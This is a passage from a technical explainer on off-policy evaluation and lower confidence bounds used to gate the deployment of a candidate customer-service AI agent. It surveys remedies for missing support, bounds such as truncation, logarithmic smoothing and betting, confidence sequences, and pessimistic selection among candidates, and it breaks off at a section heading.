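One remedy is to forbid unsupported actions. If the candidate kept the old rule and sent small disputes to a person, it would be fully supported and worth 0.78. This is better than the original candidate unless at least 60% of small disputes would end well without a person. Sachdeva and colleagues give a general version, which sets the probability of each unsupported action to zero and rescales the others. The new system then needs the old agent's probabilities at every live decision, and after several replacements it needs those of a series of earlier agents. A simple written rule is much easier to carry over. Koo and colleagues object that, after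 this restriction, the result describes a different policy from the one proposed. This is acceptable for a deployment gate as long as the shop deploys the restricted version.

Another remedy is to consider only candidates whose unsupported mass is below a limit κ. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and κ is 0.02, the unsupported actions can change the value by at most 0.02. Sachdeva and colleagues show how to impose such a limit during training by constraining the average weight.

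They compared these remedies on an image-recognition dataset and a set of credit-card transactions. They turned both into logs that showed only the reward of the chosen action, and they set all propensities below 0.01 to zero. Forbidding unsupported actions produced poor policies, probably because it often removed the best action. Limiting the unsupported mass worked well on both datasets, and so did the doubly robust estimator, which fills the gaps with a reward model's predictions. When they withheld some input features from the reward model, the methods that relied on it performed much worse, while the limit on unsupported mass was unaffected. Shifting the rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] badly damaged learning with plain inverse-propensity weights, as the bias formula predicts.

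*Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) reports a simulation in which limiting the unsupported mass did worst at every level of missing support. But the competing methods could try actions and observe new outcomes, whereas Sachdeva and colleagues compared only methods restricted to the old log. Both experiments measured how good a policy each method could learn, while a gate only has to judge an existing candidate. Limiting the unsupported mass is useful for that task because it caps the possible error.

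### Filling the gap with assumptions

The shop could instead predict the missing outcomes. The old agent succeeded in 40% of the larger disputes it resolved alone. If the same rate held for small ones, the candidate's value would be 0.76, just above the old agent's. The decision would depend entirely on that assumption. The doubly robust estimator has the same weakness, because the log cannot be used to correct its predictions for small disputes.

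Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, tested such predictions on an hour of data from Yahoo's front page, which had shown articles at random. They simulated an old policy that withheld less promising articles from users who seemed unlikely to click. The candidate policies lifted this restriction for some of those users, which left between 4.3% and 16.8% of the data points without support. The reward model overestimated the candidates' click rates, and the error grew with the share of unsupported data points. They could see this only because they also had the random data.

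They recommend reporting a range instead of a single prediction. To get the widest range, assume the missing actions all earn the lowest possible reward, then assume they all earn the highest. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach in 1990 for other kinds of missing outcomes. The width of the range is D times the difference between those two rewards. For the shop's candidate, the range runs from 0.72 to 0.82.

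The range can be narrowed with a smoothness assumption, which is that an action's average reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between contexts. To find the lower limit for an unsupported context, one subtracts L times the distance to each supported context from the average reward there, and takes the highest result. In the Yahoo data, the ranges with L = 1 were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case ranges. The assumption helps only if the old agent took the same action in nearby contexts. An entirely new action has no supported contexts, so its range remains the worst-case one.

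The data can show that a value of L is too small, but not that it is large enough, because rewards may change faster where there are no records. Khan and colleagues therefore suggest starting from the decision and asking which L would justify it. In their example, one candidate was sure to reach a click rate of 4.5% if L was at most 0.5. The shop can do the same. Suppose disputes of about £10 ended well 40% of the time when the old agent resolved them alone, and small disputes average £5. The candidate is then at least as good as the old agent if the success rate changes by no more than one percentage point per pound. Someone who knows the customers can judge whether this is plausible more easily than they could judge a whole reward model.

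These ranges account for the missing actions but not for chance error. Khan and colleagues tested this on a biological dataset with known answers. With 1,000 records, the worst-case range, widened by 0.01 at each end, contained the true value in only 75% of runs. With 10,000 records, it did so in 99.2%. A gate therefore needs to combine the worst-case calculation with a confidence bound.

Susmann and colleagues extend the approach to practical violations. They choose a propensity threshold and treat everything below it as unsupported, so a case with a propensity of one in a million receives the worst possible outcome instead of an enormous weight. A higher threshold widens the worst-case range but reduces chance error. With their method, researchers can try many thresholds and report the narrowest interval, and the stated confidence still holds. In simulations with very small propensities,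 their intervals were narrower than conventional ones and contained the true value more often. However, they assume there are no unmeasured confounders.

Ignoring missing support can make confidence intervals very misleading. In simulations by Koo and colleagues, conventional 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 60% of the time, and increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 did not steadily improve coverage. Intervals that allowed for missing support had at least 95% coverage in every setting reported. When the researchers set L to a quarter of its correct value, the coverage of these intervals fell to 93% on average.

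The same researchers studied pesticide exposure and high blood pressure in 259 participants from a Californian study of mothers. When they considered reducing all seven classes of pesticide by up to 20%, at least 97% of the resulting combinations of exposures lay within the range of the data. When they considered reducing only the neonicotinoids, a quarter of the combinations fell outside that range at a 5% reduction and nearly half at 20%, because people exposed to one pesticide were usually exposed to others. The conventional analysis found a benefit at every level of reduction. Once Koo and colleagues allowed for modest variation outside the data, reductions of 5% or more no longer had a clear effect. Similarly, each tool, type of customer and type of request may be common in an AI agent's log, while the combination that the candidate would produce never occurs.

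### Finding or creating randomness

Some methods use randomness from elsewhere in the log. Tanaka and colleagues use the randomness in people's clicks, which remains even when the list is fixed. They weight each item by its click probability under the candidate's list divided by its click probability under the old one. The resulting estimate is unbiased if every item that users might click in the candidate's list had some chance of a click in the old one, and if the reward after a click doesn't depend on the rest of the list. The click probabilities must also be accurate, and the shop would usually have to estimate them.

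Tamano bases the weights on an earlier context. Even when a rule fixes the action given a customer's present situation, the action may still have been uncertain given the situation a month earlier, so weights based on the earlier situation can be finite. The method assumes that the reward model's errors do not vary with the present situation once the earlier situation and the action are known. Both methods replace the missing support with an assumption that the shop would have to defend.

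The most direct remedy is to collect the missing outcomes. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* points out that if the shop chooses the logging probabilities itself, it can make sure that support holds. It needs to randomise only where the log has gaps. In one simulation by Tran-The and colleagues with 20 possible actions, a method given good reward estimates for 12 of them needed only about 20% as many new trials as one that started without any. Because the simulation supplied those estimates, it shows how many trials good logs could save but not how often real logs are good enough.

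The shop needs to know whether more than 35% of small disputes would end well without a person. If the true rate is 40%, a trial in which the agent resolves 600 of them alone has about a four in five chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is above 35%. To reach 600 by assigning half of all small disputes to the agent at random, the shop would need about 12,000 cases of all kinds. About 120 more customers would have a bad outcome than if a person had handled those 600 disputes. That may be acceptable when less than £10 is at stake. Where the old rule exists to prevent serious harm, keeping it is usually better than running the trial.

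## Lower confidence bounds on an agent's value

The gate uses the lower confidence bound L to allow for chance error as well as missing actions. L exceeds the candidate's true value with probability at most δ, which is 0.05 in the examples below unless otherwise stated.

### What a 95% bound means

If the shop collected many logs of the same size and calculated a bound from each, at most 5% of those bounds would lie above the candidate's true value. The shop can't tell from one log whether its bound is among them. Nor does the 95% confidence level mean that this candidate has a 95% chance of being worth at least L, because that chance also depends on how plausible a good candidate was before the shop saw the log.

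Suppose the shop tests 100 candidates, each on a fresh log, and 80 of them are worse than the system they would replace. On average, the gate would approve at most four of those 80. But if the logs are small, it might also approve only four of the 20 better ones, and then half of the approved candidates would be worse than the systems they replaced.

The bound also applies only to the average, so a candidate with an average value of 0.72 could still fail every customer with a small dispute. In the unlucky 5% of logs, the guarantee doesn't limit how far the true value may lie below L. The 5% covers only chance error, so wrong propensities or an unmeasured confounder can make the bound too high far more often.

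The difficulty is getting L close to the true value while keeping the error rate below δ. If rewards range from 0 to 1, L = 0 is a valid but useless bound, since the true value can never be lower.

### Why ordinary intervals fail

The textbook lower bound is the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors. For the candidate that resolves 80% of disputes on its own, the estimate from 1,000 disputes was 0.44 and the standard error was 0.033, so the bound is 0.385. This method assumes that the average of the weighted rewards is roughly normally distributed and that the log gives a good estimate of the standard error. Both assumptions can fail when the weights have a heavy tail.

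In the earlier case, the old agent resolved disputes alone with probability 0.001, and the candidate would do so half the time. With the usual success rates of 40% for disputes resolved alone and 60% for the rest, the candidate's value is 0.5. In a log of 1,000 records, there is a 37% chance that no dispute was resolved alone. Every weight is then about 0.5, the estimate is 0.30 and the textbook lower bound is 0.29. The interval is narrow because the log lacks the heavily weighted records that would have widened it.

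That bound is far too low, which is safe. But if the shop scores good outcomes as 0 and bad ones as −1, the same logs give an estimate of −0.20 and a lower bound of −0.21, while the true value is −0.5. The lower bound should exceed the true value in at most 5% of logs, but with this scoring it does so in at least 37%.

As with missing support, the remedy is to shift the rewards so that none is negative. Large importance weights that are missing from the logged data can then only lower the estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes such a bound as a safety certificate rather than a symmetric standard error.

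### Three general bounds

From here on, rewards lie between 0 and 1. The weighted reward of a record is X = wR, and b is the largest value X can take. Over n records, X has average X̄ and sample variance s². Thomas and colleagues started from three existing inequalities that hold for any sample size and don't assume a normal distribution.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the average and the range:

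L = X̄ − b · √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

The margin is proportional to b, even if weights of that size almost never occur. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a trial in which most patients receive a new treatment with probability 1/5, but a small high-risk group receives it with probability 1/1,000. Nearly all the weights for treated patients are 5, while the largest is 1,000. If b were 5, a margin of 0.05 would take about 15,000 records, but with b = 1,000 it takes about 600 million.

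The empirical Bernstein inequality, in the version by Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil, uses the variance as well:

L = X̄ − √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b ln(2/δ) / 3(n − 1)

The range now appears only in the last term, which shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) also distinguishes bounds that depend on the largest possible weight from bounds that depend on the average squared weight, and finds that the second kind is typically tighter.

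Anderson's inequality doesn't need b at all. It sorts the weighted rewards from smallest to largest, z₁ to zₙ, with z₀ = 0:

L = zₙ − Σᵢ (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ) · min( 1, i/n + √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ) ), for i from 0 to n − 1

Anderson's inequality gives the same lower bound as replacing the largest weighted rewards with zeros and taking the average again. The share to replace is √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)), or 4.3% for 1,000 records at δ = 0.05. The inequality requires every record to come from the same distribution, so the shop couldn't pool logs from several versions of its agent.

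For the 1,000 disputes, where b is only 4, Hoeffding gives a lower bound of 0.285, empirical Bernstein 0.315 and Anderson 0.268. All three are well below the textbook bound of 0.385 because they must hold for every distribution of weighted rewards.

### Cutting off the upper tail

Thomas and colleagues wanted the accuracy of the empirical Bernstein bound without its dependence on b. Their solution was to replace every weighted reward above a threshold c with c itself:

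Y = min(X, c)

The argument has three steps. First, lowering some values and raising none can only lower the mean, so the expected value of Y is at most the candidate's value. Second, Y lies between 0 and c, so the empirical Bernstein inequality applies to it with c in place of b. Third, any number below the mean of Y is also below the candidate's value. Therefore

L = Ȳ − √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / 3(n − 1),

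where Ȳ and s² are now the average and variance of the truncated values. The proof still works when support fails, and it allows a different threshold for each record, so it can combine logs from several old agents.

A high threshold c brings back the problem of a large range, while a low one discards too much of the candidate's real success. The proof requires c to be fixed without looking at the records that go into the bound. Otherwise the team would pick whichever threshold gave the highest bound on that log, and the 95% confidence level would no longer hold. Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside a random one-twentieth of the log, used it to find the threshold with the highest predicted bound, and calculated the actual bound on the rest. They chose the fraction by trial and error and called the scheme ad hoc.

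### The mountain-car and advertising tests

Their first test used mountain car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb another. They recorded 100,000 episodes of up to 20 decisions each under a mediocre policy and used them to evaluate a better one. An episode's weighted return is its rescaled total reward times its weight. Because that weight is the product of the weights of the episode's decisions, the largest possible weighted return was more than a billion. The largest that occurred was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

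| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Truncated bound | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The last two results are useless as lower bounds because the value can't be negative. With 100,000 episodes, Anderson's inequality replaces roughly the 430 largest values with zeros, which lowered the average from 0.191 to 0.055. The tail was so heavy that fewer than one episode in 200 contributed about 70% of the total. The best threshold for the truncated bound was around 100, where the range term subtracts less than 0.01, compared with about 130,000 without truncation.

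For the second test, Thomas and colleagues simulated an advertising system using records from a large company's website, which had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. For each user, the policy made 20 choices between two groups of advertisements and earned a reward of 1 for each click. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per user, and the candidate earned 0.086, about 12% more. The researchers could check the candidate's result by running it in the simulator.

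After 2 million episodes from the old policy, the truncated bound was 0.077, just above the old policy's value. This showed an improvement, but Thomas and colleagues noted that such a small guaranteed gain might not justify the cost of switching. After 5 million episodes, the bound was 0.0803, a guaranteed gain of 5%. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22.

They also used the formula in reverse, fixing a target value and calculating the confidence that the candidate would reach it. A manager can then see how confidence falls as the target rises, instead of relying on a single lower bound for one choice of δ.

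It took millions of episodes to guarantee less than half of the candidate's true 12% improvement, partly because clicks were so rare. It took this much data even though the propensities were exact and the simulated users never changed.

### Student-t and bootstrap bounds

Much smaller logs are enough if the shop accepts an approximate bound. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, compared two kinds. The Student-t bound is the textbook one, with a slightly larger multiplier than 1.645 in small samples:

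L = X̄ − t · s / √n

The bootstrap imitates collecting new logs by resampling the existing one. In the simplest version, a program draws n records at random from the log, putting each back before drawing the next, and calculates the estimate from them. It repeats this 2,000 times, sorts the results and takes the 100th smallest as the 95% lower bound. A refined version, BCa, corrects for skewed data.

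The three researchers call these methods semi-safe because they would be safe if a false but reasonable assumption were true. They tested the bounds on samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a skewed distribution with a known mean, running 100,000 trials at each sample size. The truncated bound was never too high. The Student-t bound's error rate was below the permitted 5% in small samples and approached 5% in large ones, while the BCa bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% throughout.

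This was a fairly easy test, because the largest of 2,000 values from that distribution is typically about five times the mean. In the mountain-car data, the largest weighted return was more than 1,600 times the mean. A bootstrap also can only redraw records in the log. If the old agent never resolved a dispute alone, none of the 2,000 resampled logs will show it doing so.

In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) report that bootstrap bounds need about a tenth as much data as guaranteed bounds. In their preliminary experiments, however, bootstrap bounds were overconfident until they rescaled the returns to between 0 and 1. Even then, error rates could exceed 5% when the log held only two episodes.

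Self-normalised estimates are also biased towards the old agent's value when the log is small, so a bootstrap bound based on them can be too high if the old agent is better than the candidate. Hanna and colleagues point out that this does little harm if the bound is used only to decide whether the candidate beats the old agent, because the bound will still tend to stay below the old agent's value.

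Approximate bounds can be reasonable because the error from treating an average as normally distributed may be smaller than the error from assuming, as all the methods do, that the future will resemble the log. But the two errors add up, and a shop can avoid the first by collecting more data. Hanna and colleagues recommend guaranteed bounds where safety is essential and the data are available. An approximate bound is still useful for planning how large a log to collect.

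### Logarithmic smoothing

Later research has narrowed the gap between guaranteed and approximate bounds. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, replaced the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. Their estimator is

V̂_LS = (1/n) Σᵢ ln(1 + λXᵢ) / λ,

where λ is a small positive number. With λ = 0.03, a weighted reward of 4 becomes about 3.8, while one of 500 becomes about 92. The logarithm never increases a value, so the bias is again downward. The lower bound is

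L = ( exp( λV̂_LS − ln(1/δ)/n ) − 1 ) / λ,

which is slightly higher than the simpler V̂_LS − ln(1/δ)/(λn). Sakhi and colleagues write everything in terms of costs, so their upper bound on cost is a lower bound on value.

They derived a family of bounds for all estimators that shrink large weights, then looked for the estimator with the tightest bound. When the bound uses only the average and the average square, that estimator truncates. For rewards other than 0 and 1, it truncates the weighted reward, as Thomas and colleagues did, rather than the weight alone. When the bound also uses all higher powers, the best estimator uses the logarithm, and its bound is never looser than the best truncated one for the same λ.

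To measure the gain, they turned a classification dataset into a log with known propensities and recorded how far each 95% lower bound was below the true value, as a percentage of that value.

| Bound | 256 records | 16,384 records |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic smoothing | 36.2% | 3.5% |
| Implicit exploration | 37.3% | 4.1% |
| Empirical Bernstein with clipped weights | 91.7% | 13.8% |
| Self-normalised | 100% | 25.7% |

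Implicit exploration, a method from earlier in 2024, adds a small constant to every propensity. Sakhi and colleagues proved that the logarithmic smoothing bound is at least as tight as the implicit exploration bound for any λ, but the measured difference is small. Logarithmic smoothing improves much more on the older methods, and it gave the tightest bounds overall across about 500 combinations of datasets, policies and noise levels.

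The shop must choose λ without looking at the rewards. Sakhi and colleagues used 1/√n in these tests, which gives a bound of 0.328 for the 1,000 disputes. A λ of 0.09 would have given 0.365, but the shop could find that value only from the variance of the weighted rewards, which it doesn't have in advance.

### Betting against a low value

Another family of bounds comes from gambling. Suppose a sceptic claims that the candidate's value is no more than ν. A gambler who disagrees starts with £1 and stakes a fraction bᵢ of it on each record before seeing the result. The record multiplies the staked money by Xᵢ/ν and leaves the rest unchanged, so after n records the gambler has

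Wₙ = Πᵢ ( 1 − bᵢ + bᵢ Xᵢ/ν )

If the sceptic is right, Xᵢ/ν is at most 1 on average, and the gambler can't expect to make money. An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 then implies that a gambler who starts with £1 has at most a δ chance of ever reaching £1/δ. If the £1 grows to £20, the shop can reject the sceptic's claim with 95% confidence. The lower bound is the smallest ν that the shop can't reject in this way.

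On the 1,000 disputes, a gambler who always stakes 5% ends with about £139,000 against a claim of 0.30, but only 15 pence against a claim of 0.40. This gambler's bound is 0.358. Any rule for setting the stakes gives a valid bound as long as each stake depends only on earlier records, but poorly chosen stakes make the bound too low to be useful.

Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, remove the need to choose a stake. They use a strategy that Thomas Cover devised for investors. It divides the initial £1 among gamblers with every possible constant stake, and each gambler bets their share separately. After n records, their combined wealth is always at least the wealth from the best constant stake divided by √(π(n + 1)). For 1,000 records the divisor is about 56. In their experiments, Ryu and colleagues used this guaranteed minimum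 as the gambler's wealth, which is faster than calculating the combined wealth itself. For the disputes, this gives a lower bound of 0.330.

If the gambler stakes b = λν/(1 + λν) on every record, solving Wₙ = 1/δ for ν gives exactly the logarithmic smoothing bound of Sakhi and colleagues. Choosing λ therefore fixes the stake in advance, whereas Cover's strategy comes close to the best stake without knowing it beforehand. The table compares all the methods on the 1,000 disputes, where the candidate's value is 0.44.

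| Method | 95% lower bound | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Student-t | 0.385 | No |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.09 | 0.365 | Only if λ was fixed in advance |
| Betting with Cover's strategy | 0.330 | Yes |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 1/√n | 0.328 | Yes |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.315 | Yes |
| Truncated at 4, with 50 records set aside | 0.311 | Yes |
| Hoeffding | 0.285 | Yes |
| Anderson | 0.268 | Yes |

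Truncation doesn't help here, because no weight exceeds 4. Its advantage appears with the enormous weights of the mountain-car test.

Ryu and colleagues also proved that, even if the weights have no upper limit, the distance between their bound and the true value shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation of the weighted rewards divided by √n, apart from a logarithmic factor. The constants in the proof are too large for practical use. For the disputes, the proof guarantees only that the bound is within 0.73 of the true value, while the actual distance is 0.11.

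Their experiments measured the quality of the policy that each bound picked from 48 candidates, not the height of the bounds. On the smallest sample from a dataset of handwritten digits, the policy picked by betting improved on an unregularised baseline by 44%, compared with 35% for logarithmic smoothing and 41% for empirical Bernstein. Betting was the best method, or statistically indistinguishable from the best, in all nine settings. Waudby-Smith and colleagues compared the widths of two-sided 90% intervals in a simulation. Their betting intervals were narrower than those from the 2015 truncated bound, though they caution that the comparison was not comprehensive.

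Betting can also use a reward model. With the doubly robust estimator, however, the gambler could lose more than the stake, because the correction term can be very negative when a record has a large weight and the model overestimates its reward. Waudby-Smith and colleagues prevent this by capping the model's predictions for records with large weights. The bound remains valid however bad the model is, as long as the propensities are correct. A looser cap gives tighter bounds in large logs but worse ones in small logs.

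### Bounding the improvement directly

The gate has to compare the candidate with the baseline, whose value is also uncertain. The simplest approach is to calculate a lower bound for the candidate and an upper bound for the baseline, each with 97.5% confidence. Waudby-Smith and colleagues show how to bound the difference itself. When the old agent is the baseline, each record contributes

θ = wR − R = (w − 1)R,

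and the average of θ estimates the improvement. It is never less than −1, so the bounds above apply after adding 1.

Estimating the difference between the two agents' values can require much less data than estimating the candidate's value alone when the agents usually act alike. The candidate that resolves every routine request alone and hands over every dispute has an estimated value of 0.780, compared with 0.755 for the old agent. A routine request that the old agent resolved alone has a weight of 1.11, so if it ended well, it adds 1.11 to the candidate's total but only 0.11 to the difference. The standard deviation per record is 0.54 for the candidate's value and 0.31 for the difference.

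With the empirical Bernstein bound, the shop would need about 4,300 typical records to show that the candidate's value exceeds 0.755, even if it treated that figure as exact. It would need only about 1,900 to show that the improvement is above zero. With the Student-t bound and the existing 1,000 records, the lower bound on the candidate's value is 0.752, which fails because it is below 0.755, while the lower bound on the improvement is 0.009, which passes because it is above zero. Whether the candidate passes the gate can therefore depend on whether the team compares the two values or bounds their difference.

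### Checking the data more than once

In the advertising test, Thomas and colleagues calculated a bound after 2 million episodes and another after 5 million. Teams naturally recalculate when the first result is inconclusive. But the stated 95% confidence applies only to a single bound calculated at a sample size fixed in advance, and each additional calculation is another chance to get a bound that is too high by luck.

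*High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally gave a limit of 2δ on the chance of a wrong approval over any number of repeated tests. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ for k tests. For a shop that checks at 95% confidence every week, the limit reaches 100% after 20 weeks and guarantees nothing. If the shop knows that it will look 20 times, it can use δ = 0.0025 each time. If it doesn't know, it needs a confidence sequence, a series of bounds L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on that satisfies

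P( V ≥ L_t for every t ) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability that any bound in the series exceeds the agent's true value is at most δ, so the team can check the bound after every record and stop at any time.

Betting bounds already have this property, because Ville's inequality applies to the gambler's wealth at every moment, not just at the end. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) used this to build sequences for logged decisions, but left open how quickly they tighten. Waudby-Smith and colleagues extended them to logs in which the old agent changes as it learns, provided the log records the propensities at each step. They also describe gated deployment, in which the operator keeps monitoring the candidate's bound and switches to the candidate as soon as the bound passes the current system's value.

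Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, uses one of their sequences that has an explicit formula. Without a reward model, the bound after t records is

L_t = X̄_t − √( 2.13 · ℓ_t · V_t ) / t − smaller terms, where ℓ_t = 2 ln( ln V_t + 1 ) + ln( 1.65/δ )

Here V_t is the sum of the squared differences between each weighted reward and the average of the earlier ones. For the 1,000 disputes, the square-root term is 0.135, compared with 0.091 for the corresponding term in the empirical Bernstein bound. The extra margin makes it valid to check the bound at any time.

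Early stopping can more than offset that disadvantage. Molitor simulated studies to find the best of ten policies, correcting for the number of policies. He first calculated the fixed sample size needed to detect a given difference between the best two, then made the true difference larger. When it was 25% larger than planned, the sequence identified the best policy with about 20% fewer records on average. When it was two to three times as large, the sequence needed 60% to 80% fewer. Savings this large are not assured when the planned difference is correct.

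He also reanalysed an experiment with 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria, which tested eight ways of reducing the spread of misinformation. The sequence ruled out two of them after about 1,000 users and a third after about 4,000. Three remained at the end, including the two that the original study found most effective.

These guarantees still require support, and Molitor's method assumes that each policy's value stays constant. In a simulation by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, the value changed abruptly after 1,000 records, and the betting sequence then failed to contain the true average. Their other sequences track the average value so far, however it changes, but that average can differ from the current value. If the shop replaces one of its agent's tools halfway through the log, a correct lower bound on the average over both periods can be higher than the candidate's value with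 the new tool.

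## Ranking candidate agents by their lower bounds

A team usually has several candidates because it tries different models, prompts and settings before proposing one. Suppose the old agent's value is 0.75. Candidate A has an estimated value of 0.80 with a 95% lower bound of 0.78, and candidate B has an estimate of 0.90 with a bound of 0.55. A mostly acts like the old agent, so its importance weights are small, while B often takes actions that the old agent rarely took.

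| Rule | Choice | Lower bound on the value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | B | 0.55 |
| Highest estimate, then the gate | Old agent, because B fails | 0.75 |
| Highest lower bound | A | 0.78 |

Researchers call ranking by lower bounds "pessimism". In the middle row, the team picks the agent with the highest estimate and checks its lower bound only afterwards. That agent fails the check, so the team keeps the old agent, although A would have passed.

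### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

An unbiased estimate is right on average for a candidate chosen in advance, but the winner's estimate tends to be too high because a candidate is more likely to win when chance raises its estimate. Suppose 20 candidates are all worth exactly 0.75 and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.05. The highest of the 20 estimates will average about 0.84. Lower bounds have the same problem, since there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 separate 95% bounds lies above the true value of 0.75. The effect is smaller when candidates are judged on the same log, because they share some of their chance errors.

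The effect is worst when some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose agent A's true value is 0.80 and agent B's is 0.70, and their margins, 0.02 and 0.35, are each 1.645 standard errors. B would have the higher estimate in about 32% of logs, but the higher lower bound in only about 2%.

Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, divide the loss from choosing the policy with the highest estimate into three parts. The first is the error in the estimate for the truly best policy. The second is the gap between that estimate and the chosen policy's estimate, which can't add to the loss because the chosen policy's estimate is at least as high. The third is the error in the chosen policy's estimate, which is the hardest to control because that policy may have been chosen only because of the error.

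### Why only a good candidate needs coverage

Let V̂(π) be the estimated value of policy π and R(π) its margin of error. Suppose that every estimate is within its margin of the true value, for all candidates at once. Let π̂ be the candidate with the highest lower bound, V̂ − R. Then for any rival π,

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − R(π̂) ≥ V̂(π) − R(π) ≥ V(π) − 2R(π).

The first step holds because the winner's lower bound is valid, and the second because no candidate has a higher bound. The third holds because the rival's estimate is at most R(π) below its true value. The winner's true value is therefore below any rival's by at most twice that rival's margin. The third step requires a limit on how far an estimate can fall below the true value, so the gate's one-sided bounds are not quite enough.

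This bound on the shortfall does not include the winner's own margin. If the team chose the highest estimate instead, the same argument would give a shortfall of up to R(π) + R(π̂), and the winner may have the largest margin of all. With pessimism, a hundred poorly covered candidates do no harm as long as one good candidate has a small margin and all the bounds hold.

In the example, A's margin is 0.02, so a team that ranks by lower bounds will never choose a candidate more than 0.04 worse than A. The guarantee relative to B is much weaker. Twice B's margin is 0.70, and even with values capped at 1, B could be 0.22 better than A. Pessimism is therefore not guaranteed to find the best candidate if the log barely covers it.

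Jin and colleagues turned this argument into a guarantee for choosing from a large, possibly infinite, class of policies that each take one fixed action per context. Earlier guarantees for choosing the highest estimate assumed uniform overlap, meaning that every action in every context had at least some minimum propensity, p_min. Apart from logarithmic factors, the shortfall was then at most proportional to

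√( d / (p_min · n) ),

where n is the number of records and d, the Natarajan dimension, measures how many different rules the class can express. Jin and colleagues replaced p_min with p*, the smallest propensity of the actions that the best policy would take. If the old agent took those actions at least 20% of the time but took some bad action only once in 10,000 cases, this guarantee is about 45 times tighter. Their result also covers logs from an agent that changed as it learned.

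The guarantee requires known propensities. Jin and colleagues left estimated propensities for future work because a small error in a tiny propensity can have a large, hard-to-bound effect. The constants are also too large to use directly. For a policy that resolves every dispute alone, the formula gives a margin of about 3.7 on the shop's log of 1,000 disputes, even in the simplest class (d = 1), although values range only from 0 to 1. Jin and colleagues tried a range of much smaller penalties in their experiments and showed that cross-validation, which tests each setting on data held back from training, could choose among them.

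The simplest simulation had five actions and no context. When the best action made up 90% of the log and the second-best only 1%, choosing the action with the highest average often missed the best one, while the pessimistic method usually chose it. When the log mostly contained the second-best action, both methods missed the best one, but the pessimistic method chose the second-best. When all five actions were equally common, the two methods performed about the same. On 33 real classification datasets converted into logs, the pessimistic method did better on many, especially where coverage was uneven.

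### Making the winner's bound valid

The proof requires all the bounds to hold at once, and so does the gate if it uses the winning candidate's bound. The simplest solution is to split the log, choose a candidate using one part, and compute a single 95% bound on the other. Chance errors in the first part then don't affect the bound, however many candidates the team compared.

The alternative is a union bound, also called a Bonferroni correction, which uses the whole log for every candidate. The chance that at least one bound is too high is at most the sum of the separate chances, even if the errors are related. With 20 candidates, as with 20 planned looks at the data, each bound gets an error rate of 0.25%, so all 20 hold together with at least 95% confidence. The count must also include any candidates that the team tried on these records and dropped.

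With 20 candidates, using a union bound and holding out half the log both multiply the margin of Hoeffding's bound by √2, or about 1.41. With 2,949 candidates, the union bound multiplies it by only 1.9, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. With textbook bounds, the union bound widens the margin more, by 71% for 20 candidates. But splitting the log also leaves the team with less data for choosing a candidate. If that candidate fails, the team can't test the runner-up on the same held-out records without a further correction.

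Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, use the whole log without having to correct the final bounds for every candidate. Their method first computes a lower bound on each candidate's improvement over the baseline. It adds random noise to each bound and to the threshold for passing, and keeps the first few candidates that pass, up to a limit such as ten. It then recomputes the bounds, correcting only for the candidates it kept. Among the candidates whose new bounds are all above zero, it picks the one with the highest estimate. If none qualifies, it returns the baseline.

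The smaller correction is valid because the noise ensures that changing any one record can change the probability of any particular shortlist only slightly. The shortlist therefore can't depend much on chance features of one log, and a somewhat stricter error rate accounts for the remaining dependence. With the settings in their experiments, a permitted error rate of 10% becomes about 8.1%. Dividing that among ten candidates with two requirements each leaves about 0.4% per bound. A union bound over 2,949 candidates with two requirements each would leave less than 0.002%.

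Cho and colleagues tested this on data from a randomised experiment in which a technology company sent text messages to some users. The new policy had to keep at least as many users as the baseline without raising messaging costs by more than 50%. The company had about 1.2 million records but used most of them to build the 2,949 candidates, which left about 13,000 for choosing and testing. Cho and colleagues drew simulated logs of various sizes from those 13,000. The table shows how often each method approved a candidate on logs of 12,000 records, and on an artificial dataset where the improvements were larger relative to the noise.

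| Method | Text messages, 2,949 candidates | Artificial data, 2,500 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| SNPL | 99.3% | 20.0% |
| Best of three ways to split the log | At most 34% | 51.3% |
| Union bound | At most 34% | 54.3% |

On the text-message data, neither SNPL nor the union bound ever approved a policy that broke the requirements. SNPL had an advantage there because the improvements were small and there were very many candidates, the conditions it was designed for. On the artificial data, where candidates were easier to tell apart, the noise SNPL adds hurt more than it helped. A team with only five candidates has little reason to use SNPL.

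### When the same log built the candidate

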